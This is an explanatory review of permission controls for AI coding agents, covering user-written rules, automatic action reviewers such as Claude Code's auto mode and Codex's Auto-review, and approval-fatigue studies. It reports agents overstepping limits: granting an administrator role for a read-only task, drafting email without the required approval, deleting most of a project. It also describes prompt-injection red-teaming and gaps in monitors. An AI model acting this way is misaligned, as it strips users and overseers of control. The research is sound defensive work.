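Users can also set limits before the agent starts, for example by forbidding it to delete anything. The rule needs no attention later and applies even to tools the user has never heard of. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether such rules protect people better than prompts do.

The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. One group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow",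 "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

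The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points below that of the model-reviewed group, but this gap was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, but did not reliably save time.

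The reason is that participants mostly chose not to set limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also blocked 11 necessary ones. In the private-information category, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask", without knowing which actions would come up.

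Overreach in this experiment was not always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and every participant with rules who saw that prompt approved it. Participants had no real money or data at stake. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that people leave broad decisions open, but weak evidence about what happens when they commit to a limit.

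Rules about consequences are also weak because software must first work out which tools they cover. Yan's program uses a language model to sort MCP tools into categories by their names, descriptions and inputs. In a simulation, "never" rules based on this sorting failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered, though the test included no deliberately misleading descriptions. Such rules can be no more reliable than the labels, and the same is true of a policy engine that relies on hints.

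### Who sets the limits

Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people make errors when they must translate what they want to protect into a very different specification language. The most dependable limits still tend to require such a language. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that developers and administrators write rules in configuration files or code, which software then enforces, while ordinary users mostly write plain sentences that the model may or may not follow. Of the 21 products in the survey, 16 let people set the agent's scope, 15 asked for approval during a task and 14 accepted written policies. No approach in the survey combined little effort with strong security.

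Limits also tend to loosen with use. Each "always allow" adds to what an agent can do, and only two of the products, Cursor and OpenClaw, offered a way to narrow that access again. Asking about every action is not a safe alternative. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, in which each prompt made the next approval more likely, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about every action. They succeeded in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. Which policy does better depends on how quickly the simulated user is assumed to tire.

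Anthropic matches access limits to the user's expertise. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a command, so they can grant exceptions to the sandbox. Claude Cowork's users often can't, so its code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen and never holds the user's main credentials. This isolation also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

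Some tools run outside the virtual machine. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of it because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to enable. Remote MCP servers run on other companies' machines, and the owners of a remote MCP server can change its code after the user has approved it.

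## The case for automatic review of each action

Limits on access don't help when a wanted action and an unwanted one need the same permission. An agent that can delete branches from a code repository can delete the user's abandoned work or a colleague's current work. Telling these apart requires comparing the action with what the user asked for. Supporters of automatic review want a model to make that comparison, because most people won't make it a hundred times a day.

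Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 1,053 paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the company's automatic reviewer. Few users take the trouble to set narrow permissions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own allow-rules for shell commands, many of them broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`.

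An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, so it can check the hundredth action as carefully as the first. It also means people don't have to predict which permissions a task will need.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode became the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and later on all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design, which the company has since extended. Each action goes through the following steps.

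1. Claude Code applies the user's own deny-rules and narrow allow-rules, which settle any action they match.
2. Read-only actions and most file edits inside the project run without review, because the user can check and undo edits through version control.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands, web requests and most calls to MCP tools, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model. It first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
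4. If the answer is to block, the same model gets the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
5. If the block stands, Claude receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

Auto mode suspends any allow-rule it recognises as broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one covering all `python` commands. Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in force, and the broad ones apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that no list of broad rules can be complete.

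The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the CLAUDE.md file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes everything Claude wrote in its own words, so Claude can't persuade the classifier to approve a deletion. Claude's descriptions of its commands are removed too, so the classifier receives `npm test` without the description "Run the test suite". Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for Claude if they look like an attempt to take it over.

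Anthropic tested other inputs for the classifier. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions, where an agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested. The chosen design still has a limitation because it omits tool results. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up.

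The classifier then applies rules that block destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using credentials the agent happened to find, and bypassing review. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific instructions. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, even "you can force-push" (overwrite a repository's history) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch.

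Anthropic designed the classifier to always block sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This rule matters in cases like Anthropic's February exercise, where the malicious request came from the user.

### The billing role

In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role. In this and two similar incidents, Claude then found a safer approach or checked with the user.

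This example shows what automatic review can add. The task required permission to grant roles, so an ordinary access limit would have blocked the task as well as the mistake, unless an administrator had listed in advance which roles Claude could grant. A person asked to approve the action would have had to know how much access the role allowed, and its name might not have made that clear.

A cruder rule might have worked as well, though. Auto mode now blocks cloud permission grants by default, which would stop the agent from granting the administrator role but might also stop it from granting the correct one. Anthropic also chose this incident to illustrate a success, so it doesn't show how often the classifier misses a mismatch.

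### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April 2026, but it reviews only actions outside a sandbox. Codex must ask before taking these actions, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a separate agent answers the requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Only those that would otherwise need a person's approval |
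| Results of tool calls | Removed | Included where relevant |
| The agent's own messages | Removed | Included, apart from hidden reasoning |
| After repeated blocks | Returns to permission prompts | Stops the agent's current turn |

The Codex reviewer reads tool results, so it has more context than Anthropic's classifier but is more exposed to planted text. It can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. If it refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again, with the user's approval included in its context.

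Codex uses a tool's annotations, among other settings, to decide which MCP calls need approval, so a false read-only hint might keep a call from reaching the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues draw on 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how automatic review reduces interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone if there had been no automatic reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

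### Results from the companies and the testers they hired

Anthropic first tested its classifier on three sets of actions, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| | First answer only | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

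The reasoning step removed nearly all the unnecessary blocks, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it might treat one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

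Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic tests. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions to run outside code or send data away. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, though they considered many of the missed cases too minor to block.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

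This evidence comes from real work, which most of the other tests didn't cover, but not from an experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common serious harm is overall.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a more demanding test. Over two weeks, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that got past the classifier. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, including those Apollo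 had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for developing its methods.

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of data or money.

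| Models and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence for auto mode, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. The drop from 19.03% to 5.83% is better evidence that review helps, although Codex also has its sandbox in that mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks aimed at the current models might succeed more often. Within weeks, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, as Willison noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

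Anthropic or OpenAI ran or commissioned all of these tests except Rehberger's. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists planted instructions. He doubts that any version could reliably recognise a malicious software package presented as part of normal set-up.

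### Results from independent researchers

Independent tests have produced less favourable results, partly because their designers looked for hard cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling old computing jobs. The goal was clear, but many of the requests did not make clear which jobs or files the user meant. The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

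Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 changes were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review. The simulated projects kept their records of jobs and stored data in such files, so an edit could have the same effect as a deletion command. In an ordinary code project, the same edit would usually be easier to undo. Even among the changes it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

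Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases came from everyday work. They also tested an early version of auto mode. Their result is good evidence that the classifier struggled with vague requests, but not that it missed four in five dangerous actions in normal use.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured something that attack tests leave out, namely how much unnecessary access a defence would allow if an agent tried to use it. They took 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and generated calls that each task did not need. In one task, the agent has to raise a standing rent payment. The same tool, with different inputs, could redirect another payment to a stranger. The score for each defence was

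*open privilege = harm-weighted unneeded calls allowed ÷ harm-weighted unneeded calls offered*

The weights range from 1 for a reversible lookup to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Auto mode scored 0.30, while the four other defences scored between 0.08 and 0.13 in their standard configurations. A list that allowed the right tools with any inputs would have scored 0.36.

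However, auto mode interfered least with legitimate work. It refused at most 2.5% of the legitimate calls in the comparison, while the other defences refused between 5.4% and 40%. It also lowered the task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic built auto mode to stop serious harm without interrupting people, and these results show how much unneeded access that design can allow.

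### Reviewing a command without seeing its effects

The same labels that mislead a person can also mislead a reviewer that reads only requests and commands. A call to `tidy_notes` fits a request for tidier notes, and the classifier can't tell from what it receives that the tool's code deletes old notes. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effects, not its wording. This works when the agent wrote the harmful code during the session, because the code appears in the tool calls, but not when the code existed before the session.

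*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a project's own tool. In one, a deployment tool deploys the project as requested but also overwrites a source file. Each dangerous task had a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code. A reviewer given only the request and command could not tell the two apart.

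The researchers also built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper saves a copy of the workspace, then runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. It records which files changed, whether the command read any passwords or keys, and whether it tried to connect to the internet. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. If the model refuses, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

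| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading the whole conversation but no report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Without the report, Caper's model could prevent harm only by treating everything as suspect, and it also blocked most of the safe tools. With the report, it prevented more harm and blocked almost no safe tools. Stricter instructions would therefore not have solved the problem for a reviewer without this information.

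Wu and colleagues did not use Claude for either the agent or auto mode's classifier, so the 62.7% may not apply to the product Anthropic sells. A malicious tool could also detect Caper's sandbox and delay its harmful actions until later, which the study did not test. Caper reviews only shell commands, so it can't check an MCP tool running on another company's server.

### What users can see and change

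Reviewing each action automatically also takes decisions away from the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They found that the commercial products often force people to choose between constant prompts and a model that reviews actions with little transparency or user control.

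The clearest case involved a misleading label in the Claude chatbot's permission settings, which let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking. The technical log recorded that the action required no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. They found no way to turn this behaviour off without giving up the tool. Codex, by contrast, had a visible setting for Auto-review, which was off by default, but it applied to every tool in a session or to none.

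The research proposals don't offer a ready replacement. Michael and Roesner examined whether the 21 proposed systems required little effort from the user, defined their rules precisely, and enforced them without depending on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and the commercial agents mostly did better on this.

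OpenAI and Anthropic both give users some control over automatic review in their coding agents. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets individual users replace it, unless their organisation has set its own. Claude Code can print its full list of block rules, and Anthropic lets organisations tell the classifier which repositories and web domains to trust. But when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the reason shown is usually just the name of a rule, and users cannot change how many blocks it takes to bring back manual prompts.

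Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the restriction can disappear along with the message that contained it. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny-rule.

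## Do people notice what they are approving?

Clearer labels help only the people who read them. Someone who clicks "allow" without looking makes the same choice whether the prompt says "Tidy notes" or "Delete every note more than a year old". People who favor access limits or automatic reviewers expect approvers to miss things. A limit on access holds whether or not anyone reads the prompt, and an automatic reviewer reads it in the approver's place. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how often people refuse a dangerous request when one appears, which researchers can measure.

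### Android's permission lists

The early measurements come from phones. Until 2015, Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Each entry had a large heading, such as "Services that cost you money", and a smaller label, such as "Directly call phone numbers". Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether these lists worked as warnings in *Android Permissions*. To work, a warning has to get a person's attention, make sense to them and affect what they do.

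The researchers first surveyed 308 users recruited through in-app advertisements. Only 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions before their latest download, while 71% said they had looked at reviews. Because people may exaggerate their caution, the researchers also watched 25 users install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security to them. After each participant passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

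| What the participant did | Participants |
|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 (17%) |
| Did not look, but knew the page listed them | 10 (42%) |
| Did not know the page listed them | 10 (42%) |

The table leaves out one person who had never installed an app without help. The two methods gave almost the same figure, although four people out of 24 is a small number, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 37%.

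Participants also understood permissions poorly. Of the 302 survey respondents who answered all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, eight (2.6%) got all three right. Only 21% of the answers were fully correct, meaning they included every correct option and no wrong one, while 53% included at least one correct option. The laboratory participants did no better than guessing on a simpler question. Nine of the 25 correctly said whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge.

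The labels caused some of this. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 35% who chose the right answer. Better headings could correct that mistake, but they could not have helped the ten people who did not know the list was there.

The study also gives a reason to treat self-reports with caution. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had turned down an app because of its permissions. In the laboratory, where the researchers asked for details, only five of the 25 participants (20%) could describe a case.

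A minority of five laboratory participants understood most permissions and had paid attention to them at least some of the time. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could protect other users by writing bad reviews of apps that request excessive permissions. That may work for an app with a million users, but it can't work for an agent's permission prompt, which one person sees once, about one command.

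### What Android changed

For newer apps, Android 6.0 replaced the list with requests for sensitive permissions while the app is running, usually when it needs them (Lake, 2015, *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*). The user can refuse a request and still use the app. *The Android Platform Security Model* (2023), first published in 2019, attributes the change to the realisation that users were not equipped to decide at installation. However, Felt and colleagues had advised against letting people decide on permissions one by one until people understood permissions better.

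Android also limits how many permission prompts users see. It grants low-risk permissions automatically and groups related ones into a single prompt. Apps can't prompt for the riskiest kinds of access, so the user has to find the setting and turn it on. A contacts picker lets someone share one contact instead of the whole address book. Later versions let users allow access only while the app is in use, or only once. Since Android 11, according to Android Developers, a user who denies a permission more than once stops seeing the prompt for it. Most of these changes narrow access or remove a decision, and don't depend on users reading prompts more carefully.

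People seem to think about the prompts that remain. For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people on their own phones for six weeks and asked for their reasons right after a decision. Participants accepted 84% of requests, and their refusal rate ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. One of their main reasons for either accepting or refusing was whether the app should need the access. In a field study described in University of Toronto's *Smartphones and privacy*, people were more than twice as likely to deny a request they did not expect.

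Asking Bonné's participants for a reason may have made them more thoughtful than usual. People could also pay attention to a prompt and still misunderstand it. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users and surveys of 1,559 people, found several common misunderstandings of the new prompts.

The frequency of the prompts matters. Bonné and colleagues recorded just over a thousand decisions, about one per person per week, while the user of a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds in a day.

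### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic measured what happens under that load in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

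The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
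| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row may matter more for design than the bottom row, which gets most of the attention. If a company had kept the classifier and also asked a person to approve whatever it let through, the person would have stopped 6 of the 116 remaining dangerous commands. The share of dangerous commands getting through would have fallen only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, people should have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both.

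Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is consistent with the result if such reviews are rare and deliberate, unlike the prompts in the experiment.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the best direct evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts, or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 prompts sooner, so part of the drop may reflect which testers got that far.

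Fatigue also can't explain the whole result, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. Cutting the number of prompts might bring the share they reject back up to 17%, which is still far too low to rely on.

An agent that goes wrong, or an attacker who controls it, may need more than one approval. If a person refuses each dangerous request with a probability of 13.6%, the chance that three in a row get through is

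*0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.64*

or about 64%. This assumes that the three decisions are independent and that everyone is equally vigilant. If people differ, the chance is higher. In the extreme case, 13.6% of people refuse every dangerous command and the rest refuse none, and all three requests get through 86% of the time. A tired user with a 5% refusal rate gives the same figure of 86%, even with independent decisions.

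The same calculation for the classifier gives about a 1 in 750 chance, but it assumes that the classifier's decisions are independent, which is much harder to believe here. A model that allows a command once will probably allow it again, so an attacker who finds a command that gets through can keep using it. Willison points out that 11% of the commands got through.

### How far the experiment carries over

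Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it was about to replace manual approval for most of its users. But the sample was large, the testers did not know what was being tested, and the sampling error on the 13.6% figure is only about two percentage points either way.

The experiment's main weakness is that the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A tester may notice that a command deletes a home directory but approve it because the directory belongs to a research vendor and will be gone in an hour. The vendor would have counted that tester as having missed the danger. The experiment measured refusals, and people refuse a command only if they notice it, understand it and care about the result.

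The score also didn't penalize blocking harmless prompts, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment.

Other conditions produce very different results. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions. The pattern of refusals across actions also suggests that they were reading.

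| Unrequested action | Approved, out of 34 people |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 |
| Read private messages | 12 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 |

Participants approved the harmless call and mostly refused the public post, but a third let the agent permanently delete a file nobody had asked it to delete. Like Anthropic's testers, they had nothing real at stake, so low stakes alone can't explain Anthropic's 13.6%. But they saw only 18 prompts, each stating the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and seven of the 18 were for actions that went beyond the task. Anthropic's testers had to pick out one bad command among many ordinary ones. Clearer labels may help, but the two tests differ in too many ways to credit the wording.

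### What an approval rate can show

Figures from daily use seem consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex.

The figure can't establish that. Nearly everything a coding agent asks to do is routine, and a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of it. The share of prompts that people refuse is

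*share refused = b × r + (1 − b) × f*

where *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *r* is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, and *f* is the share of harmless ones they refuse. A refusal rate of 3% fits a world in which 3% of requests are dangerous and people catch every one. It fits equally well if one request in a thousand is dangerous, people catch 13.6% of those, and they refuse 3% of the rest for other reasons. Only a planted request, as in Anthropic's experiment, can separate *r* from the other two.

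The formula also implies that around 30 of the 143 refusals would have happened whatever the prompt contained, if the testers refused ordinary prompts about as often as Claude Code's users do.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent when it shows them something they want to judge. A plan appears before the work starts and is written in ordinary language, and users can dislike one for many reasons unrelated to safety. The contrast with the 3% shows that people don't approve everything, but not how carefully they read commands.

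The settings people choose are better evidence, because they record decisions to stop reviewing commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had their own allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have a rule for a language interpreter, such as Python, which permits nearly as much. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case 48% had a rule that broad, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about 24% of users did. In addition, 62% of users had either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

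A developer working in a disposable virtual machine may reasonably allow everything, so a broad rule isn't proof of carelessness. But once the rule exists, improving the prompt's wording can't help because no prompt appears.

### When the prompt hides the effect

Reports of actual damage help show whether people didn't look or couldn't have known. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe flaws that had not yet hurt anyone or attacks that had only been demonstrated.

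The researchers counted problems with the user's review of actions as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the approval prompt was uninformative. Problems with user review were less common than faults in the model (168 reports) or weak safeguards in the agent's program (218).

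Several users turned protection off because it got in their way. One user of Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent, disabled deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Even a careful reader can't judge a command from an uninformative prompt. `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, the prompt showed a dense line of shell script and included an option never to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can edit. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, and can be safe in one project but destructive in another. According to Wang and colleagues, most approval prompts in current products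 show a raw command on a single line, which is about the least informative form available.

These reports can't be used to estimate how often people approve prompts without paying attention. People publish accounts of disasters but not of uneventful use, and the researchers had no separate category for someone who saw a clear prompt and approved it anyway. The reports do suggest that many of the problems would have happened even if people had read carefully, because either there was no prompt or the prompt didn't contain the information they needed.

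People are much better at noticing damage than at predicting it. In the reports that make it possible to tell, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, but full recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases with a known outcome. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files changed, so the user judges an effect instead of a command. It interrupts the user only for access to sensitive files, because it can't undo an agent's reading of a password.

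### What developers say about their own attention

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
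| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Many participants said they save their attention for certain requests. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. One interviewee called manual approval "exhausting". Another said they couldn't go through all the requests and had stopped caring after seeing many similar ones.

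Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they read carefully, and three quarters say they are especially careful with the kind of command that Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the time. Both findings could be accurate if developers guard their own machines better than a vendor's. But Felt's participants also claimed more caution than they could document, and Salerno and colleagues expect that more respondents grow careless than admit it. Their respondents had volunteered for a study of AI agents, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions.

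Some products try to learn a user's preferences from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because a person who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or in a hurry. A standing rule based on those clicks would preserve the effects of any fatigue or haste.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. By type of action, the share was highest for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%)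 and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who hand more work to agents probably hear about more problems and face more approval prompts, in ways the adjustment couldn't fully capture. That is more likely than hearing about problems making people careless. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that warnings and training will restore attention.

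Developers who inspected the line-by-line record of an agent's changes were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions, including commands that destroy data, without a close look. This may be because they are more careful in general.

The developers in these surveys still supervise their agents. In Salerno's survey, 74% manually review the changes an agent has made, and 69% interrupt or redirect it while it works. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. This is a sensible use of limited attention unless the agent makes a mistake the user can't reverse, such as leaking a key.

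### An experiment that would settle it

A better test would combine Anthropic's planted command with the real setting of Bonné's study. Developers would agree to take part in a study of how people use agents, without being told which behaviour was being studied, and then use an agent for their own work on their own machines. At some point, the software would change the text of one approval prompt to show a dangerous command, while blocking anything dangerous from running.

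The trial should randomly assign whether the test prompt comes fifth or eightieth, so that the effect of fatigue isn't confused with the traits of people who work in long sessions. It should also randomly assign whether the developer sees the raw command or a plain statement of its effects. Some participants would instead get an unusual but harmless request, to show how often people refuse out of surprise alone. Right after each participant responds, the software would ask what the prompt had requested and why they answered as they did. This would distinguish people who never looked from those who misunderstood and those who understood but didn't mind. The classifier would judge the same prompts, and an outside group would run the trial.

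An experiment would need about 530 people for each version of the prompt, a manageable number, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 13.6%. Each person could take part only once, because anyone who learns of the trick will read the next prompt more carefully than usual.

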